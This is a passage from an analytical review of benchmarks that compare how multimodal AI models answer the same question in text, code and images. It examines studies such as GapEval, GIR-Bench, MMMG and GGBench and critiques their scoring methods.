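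The closest thing to a proper baseline comes from Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*. They gave three open models questions from XModBench with either a picture or a recording and always took the most probable answer, so random sampling played no part. Separately, they kept the modality the same and moved the four options to different letters. A model with a stable answer should follow that answer to its new letter. Cho and Park did this to check a measurement inside the models, but their figures also allow a comparison:

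| Model and task | Different answers to picture and sound | Answer not kept when options moved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, general knowledge | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, spatial | 65% | 38% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general knowledge | 61% | 37% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, spatial | 54% | 63% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, general knowledge | 36% | 12% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, spatial | 70% | 22% |

In five of the six cases, switching the modality changed answers more often than moving the options did, which suggests that modality has an effect of its own. But moving the options still changed answers a third to three-fifths as often as switching the modality in those five cases, and more often in the sixth. Random guessing would give 75% in both columns, so the spatial results may partly reflect guessing.

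Reordering the answer options tests something different from rewording the question. A model that tends to choose option A, for example, would look unstable when the options are reordered but consistent across modalities. A better test would give the same model several paraphrases and several pictures of each question, then compare how often its answers disagree within each modality and between modalities.

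### Diagrams that a model can answer without reading

Background knowledge can cause the opposite problem by making a model seem to have read an image when it hasn't. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) tested models between June and September 2024 on simple diagrams with arrows connecting random items. GPT-4o almost always recognized the items when they appeared as words, but it identified which ones were connected only 76.6% of the time. On real scientific diagrams, which are usually more complicated, it correctly answered 84.1% of the relation questions that drew on background knowledge.

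The real diagrams mostly showed familiar facts, such as which animals eat which. When the researchers asked questions about connections in real diagrams that did not draw on such knowledge, GPT-4o scored 73.9%, close to its result on the random diagrams. The researchers also made new artificial diagrams in which the connected items were related in meaning, and GPT-4o's score rose from 76.6% to 82.8%.

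In one example, GPT-4o gave the same answers about a food web after they removed all the arrows, and again after they added random arrows that contradicted the originals. This is only one diagram, but it shows how a model could pass a paired test by answering from memory in both modalities. The researchers go too far when they call diagram understanding an illusion, since guessing among four options would earn only 25%. A model can't answer REST's equations from memory, because no background knowledge can supply the value of A.

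### Models of 2026

Some newer models do about as well on clean pictures of text as on typed text. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, GPT-5.2 scored 92.3% on typed MMLU questions and 90.9% on pictures of them, and it did slightly better on arithmetic with pictures. Results on real documents varied more. GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9% to 77.3% when questions about scientific papers came with images of the relevant pages, but fell from 97.5% to 71.7% when a screenshot of a Wikipedia page replaced the typed passage. Page images may contain more or less text to search than the typed versions, so these differences are hard to attribute to modality alone.

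*VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that 18 models scored an average of 15.2 points higher on typed questions than on the same questions shown as pictures of text, when the questions included no other image. The gap was 10.5 points on a broader set that included questions with other images. Part of the gap remained after separate software converted the pictures back to text.

The largest comparison, *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, July 2026), took 1,516 MMLU questions and replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with generated images, between four and five per question on average. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, with drops ranging from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. The tests included models from the GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 generation, which newer releases have since overtaken.

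Models built to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Asking a model to think step by step did not reliably reduce the gap, so the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from training. Ten times more training computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller.

Much of the drop seems to come from difficulty recognizing what the pictures show. When Hua and colleagues replaced the natural images with pictures of the written words, the gap became much smaller. People choosing among four options identified about nine in ten of the natural images, so a question with several pictures could easily contain an ambiguous one. The selection of questions may also have favored text, because the researchers kept only those that another model had answered correctly both in typed form and from written captions of the pictures. Running all 42 models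 on those captioned questions would provide the rewording baseline that most of these studies lack.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (September 2026) examines how models handle conflicting evidence. The models it checked used evidence differently when it came as pictures of written passages than when it came as typed text. They could transcribe the pictures almost perfectly, so ambiguous pictures can't explain the difference. Changing the look of a whole passage had little effect on their answers, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect.

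## One question answered in words and in pictures

REST varies how a question is presented to a model, but the model always answers in text. In other tests, the model gets the same question twice and answers once in writing and once with a picture. Models do better in writing on most of these tests. This seems to contradict the claim in a 2023 paper that models are better at creating things than at understanding them.

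### What the Generative AI Paradox compared

West and colleagues, in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), started from a puzzle: models could produce text and images that few people could match, yet they made mistakes that few people would make. Their hypothesis is about models relative to people. If g is a score for producing something and u is a score for understanding it, then for a given task:

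if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε,

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes summaries as well as a model does should be much better than the model at telling a good summary from a bad one. A model could score higher on understanding than on generation and still fit the hypothesis, as long as people scored higher still.

For text, the researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets. The models wrote their own answers in one version of each task and had to choose the right answer from a list in the other. On ten datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse than people at choosing them. On seven of those, both models did.

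For images, they used separate models. Midjourney drew the pictures, while CLIP and OpenCLIP, which measure how well an image fits a caption, chose the better of two pictures. Half of the pairs were easy, because the wrong picture came from a different prompt. In the hard pairs, both pictures came from the same prompt and one contained a subtle mistake. These are the results for one version of OpenCLIP, in percent:

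| Source of the prompts | Midjourney drew it correctly | OpenCLIP, all pairs | OpenCLIP, hard pairs | People, hard pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO | 85.0 | 81.7 | 63.5 | 85.7 |
| PaintSkill | 80.4 | 85.3 | 70.8 | 98.6 |
| T2I-CompBench | 71.2 | 84.5 | 69.0 | 94.0 |
| DrawBench | 62.6 | 84.5 | 69.1 | 100.0 |

On three of the four sets, OpenCLIP was better at picking than Midjourney was at drawing, the same direction later studies found. But I wouldn't read much into the order, because on the hard pairs alone, drawing scored higher on three of the four sets. Guessing would also get half of the pairs right, and Midjourney had four attempts at each prompt.

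The comparison with people is more solid, at least for picking. For drawing, West and colleagues did not test people. They assumed an average person couldn't match Midjourney's style, which is probably true, but style is different from getting the facts of a scene right.

So these findings do not contradict each other much. The 2023 study found that models fell short of people on understanding, and its image results came from different models for drawing and judging. The later studies test whether one system can give the same answer in words and pictures. Even within the 2023 study, whether GPT-4 was better at generating or judging depended on the task. When it had to write text under strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence with certain words in fixed positions, it was often better at checking the rules than at following them.

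### GapEval's four categories

GapEval, which Wang, Chen and colleagues published in February 2026 alongside fine-tuning experiments, contains 646 questions in four categories:

- World knowledge questions describe something without naming it. One asks which animal is common in cancer research because of its genetic similarity to humans, and the matching image prompt asks for a picture of that animal.
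- Numerical perception questions show, for example, three ducks and two birds, and ask for the numbers to be swapped.
- Instruction following questions ask for a change to a picture, such as removing a fruit knife. The model either describes the changed picture or draws it.
- Reasoning questions include physics, logic and exam problems.

GPT-5-mini judged each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference text and a reference image. In the world knowledge category, it had to treat any picture nearly identical to the reference image as a copy and reject it. ChatGPT-5's near-exact film posters might have failed under that rule.

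For world knowledge, the GPT-Image-1 row gives 95.91% right in words, 68.03% right in pictures and 66.67% right in both. The other outcomes follow by subtraction:

- right in words only: 95.91 − 66.67 = 29.24%
- right in the picture only: 68.03 − 66.67 = 1.36%
- right in neither: 100 − 66.67 − 29.24 − 1.36 = 2.73%

The same calculation works for the other categories (all figures except the Gap Score are percentages):

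| GPT-Image-1 row | Both | Words only | Picture only | Neither | Gap Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| World knowledge | 66.7 | 29.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 44.5 |
| Numerical perception | 7.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 72.0 | 83.9 |
| Instruction following | 86.2 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Reasoning | 51.0 | 22.0 | 5.1 | 21.9 | 53.3 |

The world knowledge percentages exactly match these counts out of 147 questions: 98 right in both forms, 43 in words only, two in the picture only and four in neither. Wang, Chen and colleagues say they averaged over ten runs, but such averages would rarely come out as whole numbers of questions. The closed systems may therefore have been scored on only one answer per question in each form. If so, some of the splits between words and picture could be due to chance.

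Still, the mismatches were very lopsided, with only the written answer right in 43 cases and only the picture right in two. The written answer was right in 98 of the 100 cases where the picture was right, but the picture was right in only 98 of the 141 cases (about 70%) where the written answer was right.

### Which model wrote the answers?

GPT-Image-1 makes images, so another model must have written the text answers in its row. According to a caption in the GapEval paper, that model was GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini also has its own row, where its text score on world knowledge is 97.28%, compared with 95.91% in the GPT-Image-1 row, and the scores differ in the other three categories as well. Wang, Chen and colleagues may have run GPT-5-mini twice, or used a different model for the table. Either way, the GPT-Image-1 row compares two models, so it can't show that one model answers correctly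 in words and incorrectly in pictures.

BAGEL gives better evidence of that, because one network produces both kinds of answer. It answered 35.9% of world-knowledge questions correctly in words but not in the picture, and the reverse was true for 6.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the study treats as a single unified model, had a similar split of 35.4% and 3.4%.

A model can also do better in pictures than in words. On instruction following, BAGEL got 29.4% of questions right only in the picture and 12.8% right only in words. Here the model already has the original picture and the requested change, so it doesn't have to recall anything. Describing a picture that doesn't exist yet may simply be awkward. One model failed the fruit knife question because it described the original picture, including the knife.

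Some paired prompts also differ in more than the form of the answer. One reasoning question asks what happens to the water in a U-shaped tube when wind blows over the right side. The text version asks for the result, but the image version states that the water rises on the right and asks for a drawing of it. A correct drawing therefore doesn't show that the model worked out what happens to the water.

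A few figures in the results are hard to believe. UniPic2, for example, supposedly got 7.86% of the reasoning questions right in both forms but only 3.93% right in pictures, which is impossible. UniWorld-V1's pictures were right on 92.7% of world knowledge questions, nearly 25 points above GPT-Image-1. That is possible, but UniWorld-V1 got less than half of GPT-Image-1's score on GIR-Bench, another test of drawing from indirect descriptions.

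### How the Gap Score works

To sum up each model in one number, Wang, Chen and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count how many text answers and how many pictures each model got right.
2. Estimate an ability θ for each model in text and another in images, along with a difficulty β for text and another for images. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The method also pulls each model's abilities towards the average of all the models.
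3. Take the difference between the two abilities, ignoring its sign, and call it d. The initial gap is G = d / (1 + d), which is always between 0 and 1.
4. Convert G to log-odds, ln(G / (1 − G)). Add twice the share of questions the model got wrong in both forms and subtract twice the share it got right in both. Then convert back and multiply by 100.

A rough version of the calculation leaves out the fitted difficulties and the pull towards the average, so the ability difference, d, is the difference between the log-odds of the two accuracies. For GPT-Image-1's world knowledge row, d is 3.15 − 0.76, or about 2.40, which gives an initial gap of 0.71. The last step lowers the gap to about 0.40, so the score is 40, compared with the published score of 44.5.

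For numerical perception, d is only about 1.10 and the initial gap is 0.52. But the GPT pair got 72% of these questions wrong in both forms, so the final adjustment raises the score to about 80, close to the published 83.9. This adjustment reverses the order of the two categories. World knowledge has the larger difference between words and pictures and more questions with split results (30.6% against 21%), but its Gap Score is about half as high.

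The Gap Score therefore mixes inconsistency with inability, and it doesn't show which form did better. Wang, Chen and colleagues chose item response theory because some questions are harder than others, but their formula has only one difficulty value for all text answers and one for all pictures, so it doesn't distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

The score seems fairly stable when the judge changes. Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Gemini 3 Flash in a check on eight models. Scores moved by up to about six points, and only BAGEL and UniPic2 swapped places in the ranking.

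They also found that models with lower Gap Scores did better on GIR-Bench, and concluded that narrowing the gap is a prerequisite for real-world applications. I think this conclusion goes too far, because getting more questions right in both forms directly lowers the Gap Score, so stronger models would tend to have lower scores anyway. The four outcomes are simpler and more informative than the Gap Score.

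### Naming a thing or describing it

If a model draws the wrong picture for a world knowledge question, it could mean that the model didn't work out what to draw, or that it knew but couldn't draw it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *GIR-Bench*. They collected 300 animals, plants and places, and had GPT-4o write an indirect description of each. People then checked that each description fitted only one thing.

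Each model drew from the description and also from a plain prompt, such as "a photo of" followed by the thing's name. One description was of the *Charging Bull*. Without naming it, the prompt described a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 as a gift after the 1987 stock market crash, and that now stands near the New York Stock Exchange. Qwen-Image drew the sculpture correctly from its name but not from the description.

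So Qwen-Image could draw the sculpture, but it had trouble inferring the bull from the description, which never mentions one. Every model that Li and colleagues compared this way did worse with descriptions than with names, often by a wide margin.

They scored the drawings with DINOv3, a vision model that turns each image into a list of numbers. The score is the average similarity between the drawing's numbers and those of real photographs of the same thing. Both prompts use this scale, so their scores can reasonably be compared. Some of the drop could still come from the setting. A description that mentions the stock exchange may produce a picture with more buildings and a smaller bull, which could lower the similarity even if the sculpture is right.

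The benchmark also tests understanding by showing models the photographs and asking questions about them. BAGEL scored 0.937 on this test and 0.295 on drawing from descriptions. The difference of 0.642 is meaningless because the understanding score is the share of answers that were right, while the drawing score is an average similarity. A drawing score of 0.295 therefore doesn't mean that 29.5% of the drawings were right. Even two real photographs of the same sculpture would rarely have a similarity of 1.

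The two tests also involve different tasks, since the model names what is in a photograph in one and makes a picture from a description in the other. A model could recognise the *Charging Bull* in a photograph without knowing who made it. The high recognition scores therefore can't establish that knowledge and basic reasoning are not the main problem, though Li and colleagues take them as a sign of this. It would be better to give the model the same description and have it name the thing in text.

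Another of their examples is closer to this check. They asked BAGEL for a picture containing a famous phrase that the prompt only described. In its written reasoning, BAGEL correctly identified the phrase as "I Have a Dream" and wrote a more explicit prompt containing it, but the picture didn't show the words. When the researchers gave BAGEL that prompt as a new request, it drew the phrase correctly.

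BAGEL could therefore work out the phrase and could draw it, but it failed to do both in one step. InternVL3-8B had similar trouble with pictures of arithmetic problems, which it could transcribe and solve only in separate steps. The BAGEL case is a single example, but it is much better evidence of where the failure occurs than the benchmark's averages.

Li and colleagues suggest that many unified models lose information because the language part passes too little to the image generator. That might explain failures in joined systems, but it fits BAGEL less well because BAGEL has no narrow connection between the two parts.

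Written reasoning helped BAGEL on some tasks. One kind of prompt asks for ducks and dogs with four animals and ten legs in total, so the right picture has three ducks and one dog. BAGEL's score on such problems rose from 0.056 to 0.249 when it reasoned first. But its score on described phrases fell from 0.163 to 0.120.

### Writing the answer inside the picture

In the test by Jiang and colleagues, models answered questions in text and inside an image, with copying a given answer as the control. These are the scores for correctness, out of 100:

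| Model | Answer in text | Answer in an image | Copying a given answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UniLIP | 84.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| BLIP3-o | 83.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| BAGEL | 77.0 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen-Image | not tested | 6.5 | 48.4 |
| LongCat | not tested | 6.9 | 1.9 |

Most of the large drop between the first two columns could come from poor lettering rather than a failure to carry knowledge into images, because the three unified models in the table also failed the control. Some of the test's questions come from mathematics and programming datasets and can have long answers, which makes the lettering harder.

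Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as good at copying text and blame poor alignment between modalities. This may be partly because their overall score includes legibility. BAGEL scored 60.3 for legibility when copying, even though little of the text was correct. They also point out that models' scores for copying and answering were hardly correlated, but when nearly all the answers are wrong on both tasks, there is little variation to correlate.

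Qwen-Image is the most interesting case because it copied text fairly well but rarely produced the right answer. That suggests lettering wasn't its only problem. But without a score for its text answers, the test can't show that it knew the right ones. Newer models with more reliable lettering would make better subjects.

### When the prompt contains all the facts

If models mainly have trouble working out what to draw, they should do better when the prompt spells everything out. The drawing prompts in the scene test by Wang, Zekas and colleagues do this. GPT-Image-1.5 had the best drawing score, 0.804. GPT-5 scored 0.684 on questions about the photographs. BAGEL scored almost the same on both tasks (0.725 for drawing and 0.724 for questions), while Janus-Pro did worse at drawing than at answering questions (0.499 against 0.681).

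Models don't always do worse in pictures than in words, although these tasks differ too much to compare the two scores directly. The scenes contain eight to ten objects on average, and the open models lost many of their drawing points when the scoring software couldn't find an object, either because the model had left it out or because the software had missed it. When the software found both objects in a relation, every open model scored above 0.84 on drawing that relation.

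Wang, Zekas and colleagues also measured agreement fact by fact. Agreement is the average of 1 − |g − u|, where g is the drawing score for a fact and u is the score for the matching question, both between 0 and 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored highest at 0.706, followed by BAGEL at 0.675. MMaDA came third at 0.630, but mostly because it was wrong in both forms. When the researchers weighted agreement by accuracy, MMaDA's score fell to 0.144.

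Even the top scores are less impressive than they look, because some agreement would occur by chance. If every fact were scored right or wrong and the results of the two tasks were unrelated, Gemini's accuracies alone would produce an agreement of about 0.64, and BAGEL's about 0.60. Partial credit would probably raise these baselines. A model's correct answer in words was therefore only weak evidence that it would draw the same fact correctly.

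*Unison* (2026) compares the two forms more directly. The tested model draws a scene from a description, and a judge model answers a question about the drawing. The tested model also answers the same question itself. This avoids breaking every drawing down into a list of facts, but the result depends on how well the judge reads the picture.

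## Diagrams drawn as images and as code

When a model draws the wrong picture, the picture rarely shows which step went wrong. Diagrams are more informative because a model can also write them as code, which separate software turns into a picture. The code can be in TikZ, a drawing language with commands for lines, circles and labels; SVG, a format for web graphics; or Python, with a plotting library. The same fact can therefore appear in a sentence, in code, or in an image that the model draws directly as pixels.

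### A water molecule in three forms

Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *FEYNMAN*, use the example of a water molecule to distinguish what they call knowledge elicitation from visual production. A model has to recall that the molecule has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, then choose how to show them, such as balls joined by sticks, and organize those parts in an image. That last stage involves layout, or deciding where each part goes, and rendering, or making the visible marks.

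Suppose the diagram also has to show the real angle between the bonds, about 104.5°. With the oxygen at (0, 0) and bonds one unit long, the hydrogens belong at about (−0.79, −0.61) and (0.79, −0.61). A model that swaps the sine and cosine would put them at (−0.61, −0.79) and (0.61, −0.79), which makes the angle 75.5°. Here is how this mistake and three others might look in each form:

| Mistake | Sentence | Program | Pixel image |
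|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact about the shape | "The atoms lie in a line" | Sets the angle to 180° | Straight molecule |
| Wrong choice of parts | Correct | Three circles labelled H | Three hydrogens |
| Wrong layout | Correct | Sets the angle to 104.5° but miscalculates the positions | Molecule bent too sharply |
| Failed rendering | Correct | Missing semicolon, so no picture | Smudged letters or a broken bond |

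The sentence reveals only the wrong fact. The program can reveal all four mistakes and often shows which one occurred. The pixel image shows that something is wrong, but a wrong angle in a drawn molecule could come from a wrong fact or from careless drawing.

Real pixel images have the same ambiguity. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image, when asked for a diagram of a cell-signalling pathway, labelled mTORC1 as "mTJRC1" and "mTERC1". These are so close to the right name that poor lettering is the likely cause. The same paper lists a more serious kind of error, in which an arrow shows one molecule activating another that it actually inhibits. *SciIR* (2026) found that Qwen-Image-2512 drew molecules that broke the rules on how many bonds an atom can form. The model may not have learned those rules, or it may have drawn an extra line.

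### ScImage and simple scientific figures

*ScImage* (Zhang, Eger and colleagues, 2025) compares diagrams produced through code with diagrams generated directly as images. Its 404 prompts test attributes, numbers and positions, separately and in combination. One describes a transparent box containing three red balls and five black ones. The seven models included GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Llama 3.1 8B, which can write TikZ or Python, and DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, which generate pixels. Eleven scientists rated the results for correctness, relevance and scientific style.

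GPT-4o did reasonably well on simple prompts that tested one skill, but every model had trouble when a prompt combined several. Of the 2,828 outputs, 308 (11%) failed to compile and automatically scored zero. Some models drew pixels directly and had nothing to compile, so the failure rate among outputs written as code must have been higher.

A zero makes sense for a user who needs a picture, but it gives a missing bracket the same score as a completely wrong drawing. ScImage mainly tests drawing, because most of its prompts state what the figure should contain. For example, drawing a binary tree with 12 nodes requires knowing what a binary tree is, but little other recall.

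### MMMG and facts that the prompt leaves out

*MMMG* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) requires much more recall. It contains 4,456 short prompts in ten subjects, from pre-school to PhD level. In one, the model has to show the structure of a neuron and how a signal travels along it, without being given the names of any parts. The reference answer is a graph with nine items, such as the axon and the nucleus, and eight relations between them, such as the cell body containing the nucleus.

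OpenAI's o3 checked which items and relations each picture clearly showed. The score is

readability × (1 − graph edit distance),

where the graph edit distance measures how much the picture's graph differs from the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Readability depends on the number of separate regions in the picture. It is 1 for up to 70 regions and falls steadily to 0 at 160. A picture with 115 regions and a distance of 0.4 would therefore score 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100.

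Of the 21 existing models, GPT-4o scored highest at 50.20, followed by Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) at 45.73. BAGEL scored 15.02. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.78 on pre-school prompts to 38.60 on PhD prompts.

Luo and colleagues also sorted the low-scoring pictures by their main problem. Of GPT-4o's, 47.3% lacked required items, 52.5% had missing or unclear relations, and only 0.2% were hard to read. For Infinity, a weaker model, 46.6% were hard to read. GPT-4o therefore failed more on content than on legibility.

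That doesn't mean GPT-4o lacked the knowledge, because the benchmark doesn't test the same facts in writing. Some omissions may also be reasonable choices. The reference for a solubility diagram includes temperature, stirring and pressure, but a model that could explain stirring in writing might still leave it out of a simple poster.

At least some of the image model FLUX.1-dev's poor results probably came from not having worked out what to draw. On its own, it scored 19.13, and when o3 rewrote the prompts at greater length, the score fell slightly to 18.10. The score rose to 34.45 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote out reasoning about what to draw and Luo and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev to use such reasoning. They credit the reasoning, but the 16,000 training pictures, which came from GPT-4o, could explain part of the gain. A version that used summarized reasoning from o3 reached only 26.62, which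 suggests that the text mattered too.

### Leaving the layout to other software

Wen and colleagues went further with FEYNMAN, a system in which the language model doesn't handle layout. The model first lists facts about a subject and plans how to show them. It then writes a short program in Penrose, a diagramming language that separates a diagram's content from its appearance. For a water molecule, the content would be the atoms and bonds, without coordinates.

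Penrose turns the content into an optimization problem. If p is the list of positions and sizes, Penrose looks for the p that makes

E₁(p) + E₂(p) + … as small as possible, while P₁(p) + P₂(p) + … = 0.

Each P is a penalty that is zero only when a requirement holds, such as a label staying inside its circle. Each E measures how far the layout is from a preference, such as wide spacing. The language model never calculates a position, so it can't confuse sine with cosine. Several vision models then score the picture, and the language model revises its program if the scores are too low.

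FEYNMAN used GPT-4o-mini to produce 10,693 programs. Penrose drew each one in ten layouts, which gave 106,930 diagrams for less than $400. The researchers also gave five prompts to two older systems and kept the best of three attempts. None of the images from Flux-Pro, which generates pixels, had legible text that matched the prompt. AutomaTikZ, which writes TikZ, produced working code for only three of the five prompts.

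This shows that a fairly weak language model can supply the content of many diagrams if other software handles the layout. It doesn't show how much separating content from layout helped, because FEYNMAN also had documentation, worked examples and several rounds of feedback. The model also chose which facts to draw, so it could avoid subjects it didn't know.

### The same construction as a plan, a program and a picture

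*GGBench* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing all three forms. The benchmark has 1,411 geometry constructions, such as a regular pentagon inside a circle. Language models wrote a plan in words and then a program for GeoGebra, a geometry tool. Image-generating models drew the construction directly, and some also wrote a plan. GPT-4o graded the plans and final pictures out of 100.

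| Model | Plan | Programs that ran (%) | Final picture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 62.01 | 79.02 | 37.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.19 | 75.34 | 30.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.16 | 54.36 | 20.48 |
| GPT-4o | 59.73 | 7.87 | 2.66 |
| Nano Banana | 58.54 | – | 22.81 |
| BAGEL | 23.07 | – | 19.99 |

GPT-4o's plans were nearly as good as GPT-5's, but its programs hardly ever ran. The benchmark's other image measures suggest that failed programs scored zero. If so, GPT-4o's working programs averaged about 34 (2.66 / 0.0787) and GPT-5's about 47 (37.36 / 0.7902). That gap is far smaller than the one in the table, although GPT-4o's few successes may have been on easier problems.

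Nano Banana drew its pictures directly, so it had no program that could fail. Its plans were almost as good as GPT-5's but its pictures were worse, which suggests that it could describe some constructions better than it could draw them. But the plans and pictures were graded by different rules, so the 36-point difference between its two scores has no clear meaning. The models also received a reference image with each problem, which left them less to recall. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the reference solutions.

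### Does code draw better than pixels?

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Image Synthesis*, tested models that draw images directly and models that write code to draw them, using about 1,400 science problems. They asked Gemini 3 Flash questions about each picture and passed the picture only if every answer was right. Pictures from Qwen-Image passed 38.86% of the time, compared with 56.38% for pictures drawn by Qwen3's code. The gap was much smaller between Google's best models, at 73.41% for Nano Banana Pro and 77.87% for code from Gemini 3 Pro. Each pair compares two different models, so the method of drawing may not explain the whole difference.

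In *Math-Vision Diagrams*, Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues (August 2026) gave nine code-writing models and two image models the same 2,920 descriptions of mathematical diagrams. Nano Banana Pro returned a picture 99.6% of the time, but only 70.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs compiled. When Gemini's programs compiled, their lines matched the originals best, with an overlap of 0.095 compared with 0.077 for Nano Banana Pro. Both scores are very low, partly because an otherwise correct triangle can score badly if it is slightly out of position.

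GPT-5.4, by contrast, returned a picture for 90% of the prompts, but its pictures had the worst scores. Kashyap and colleagues found that it often wrote elaborate code that compiled but drew the wrong diagram because the coordinates were miscalculated. The descriptions already contained the required shapes and labels, so these mistakes are poor evidence that the model lacked knowledge.

### What the 36.14% figure measures

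*Solving Is Not Drawing* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a geometry benchmark from the same month, tested five models on drawing 954 competition problems in Asymptote, another drawing language. Each model attempted the problems once with the full solutions and once without them. Across these ten runs, the paper reports an "average compile success rate of only 36.14%", which is the average share of programs that rendered without error. The rate doesn't measure whether the geometry was correct, so a program could draw the wrong triangle and still count as a success.

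For a separate geometry score, GPT-5.4-mini compared each rendered diagram with one a person had made, and the average was 46.58 out of 100. This score seems to leave out programs that didn't render. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 53.2 in a run where only 22.0% of its programs worked, which would be impossible if failures had counted as zero.

Asymptote probably accounts for much of the low compile rate. Kimi K2.5's rates were 22.0% and 30.9% here but 81.8% in *Math-Vision Diagrams*, where it could choose among TikZ, SVG and Python. The problems were different, and that benchmark also repaired some incomplete TikZ files, but the gap is still large. Peng and colleagues gave each model one attempt and no chance to fix errors. Their instructions also asked for titles, axis labels and legends where appropriate, which geometry problems rarely need.

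They conclude that models can solve geometry problems that they can't draw. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the five models could solve the 954 problems. They relied on published results from a 2025 competition, some of which were for other models in the same family. Their better evidence is that giving the models the full solution didn't raise any of the five geometry scores, though this is also uncertain because the set of programs that rendered differed between the two runs.

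*GeoBuildBench* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2026) measures wrong geometry more clearly. It checks separately whether a program runs, whether it creates the required objects, and whether conditions such as parallel lines hold. Models had up to five attempts at each of 489 textbook problems, with feedback after each attempt. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 78.9% and Gemini 3 Flash on 75.3%. Most failures came from missing objects or unmet conditions, not from programs that failed to run.

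There is less evidence about the models of late 2026. *AssemblyWorld* (2026), published in September, tested models on assembling 3D objects, which is related to drawing diagrams but not the same. Astra and Fable, two of the leading models, finished all 100 tasks without a timeout or execution error, while DeepSeek finished only 49 and got the geometry wrong in every one. Execution failures may therefore be disappearing in the strongest models. *HistGramBench* (2026), from November, checks the relations and labels in TikZ copies of historical diagrams, but a model copying a diagram doesn't have to recall it.

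### When a wrong diagram is evidence of missing knowledge

A program that fails to compile is almost no evidence about whether the model knows the fact it was asked to draw. A misspelled label or a misplaced line is only slightly stronger evidence. The same factual error in text, code and image is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. If a model writes that water is a straight molecule, sets the angle to 180° in its code and draws the atoms in a straight line, poor drawing can't explain all three errors.

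If only the picture is wrong, an investigator can add the missing fact to the prompt and ask for the picture again. A picture that is still wrong points to poor drawing, although the model may also have lacked the fact. A correct picture shows that the model can draw the fact when the prompt supplies it, so the model originally either didn't know the fact or didn't use it. A written question can help to distinguish the two. BAGEL, for instance, failed to draw "I Have a Dream" because it didn't use what it knew.

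Most errors in *ScImage*, *Math-Vision Diagrams* and *GeoBuildBench* point to trouble with drawing or construction rather than missing knowledge, because the prompts supply most of the facts. The prompts in *MMMG* leave the facts out, so its errors could come from either cause. An inhibition arrow drawn as activation would suggest missing knowledge only if the prompt hadn't specified the relation and the model also got it wrong in writing.

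## Facts learned from pictures and tested in words

When a model draws a wrong diagram, or when ChatGPT-5 describes a film poster incorrectly, the error doesn't show what the model learned in training. Fine-tuning on invented facts removes much of that doubt, because facts such as a made-up person's eye color aren't on the web. Researchers can present a fact only in pictures and then ask for it in words. The model can still guess, or a caption can accidentally reveal the answer, but researchers can check for both.

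### Portraits of people who don't exist

Aerni and colleagues generated 600 portraits, one for every combination of four eye colors, six hair colors, five hairstyles and five accessories. Age, face shape and other details vary at random. They gave each portrait a random name, such as Halsey Welson. The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw each portrait from its name alone.

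They updated only the language backbones, which also generate the text answers, and left the image decoders unchanged. Otherwise a decoder might have memorized the portraits, and it would be no surprise if the model couldn't describe them.

A vision model checked the four attributes in each new portrait. The fine-tuned models also answered multiple-choice questions about the same people, given only their names. Guessing would get about 20% right. Both models scored only slightly higher than that on the questions, and about three times as high in the portraits. They were most accurate on different attributes in the portraits than on the questions.

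### 22 made-up words

A model could pass the portrait test by memorizing 600 pictures. Each prompt in a second experiment therefore consisted of four made-up words, one each for a shape, its position, the background color and the background pattern. "Leamasifer", for example, meant a triangle. The 22 words can describe 840 different images (7 × 4 × 6 × 5). Aerni and colleagues trained the models on 672 of them and held back the other 168.

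Both models drew most of the held-out combinations correctly, so they must have learned what individual words depict rather than just linking whole prompts to whole pictures. But when the researchers asked which ordinary word matched each made-up one, the models did little better than guessing. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, yet it scored below the 25% expected from guessing on questions about position.

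Its best result in words was about 23% on shapes, where guessing would get 14%. Aerni and colleagues treat this as better than chance, but they asked only one question per word, for a total of 21 shape questions across three training runs. That is about five right answers, compared with three from guessing. The portraits, with 2,400 questions per run, are better evidence that the models fail in words, while the made-up words better support the claim that they learned more than pixels.

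### Naming a person from a picture or a description

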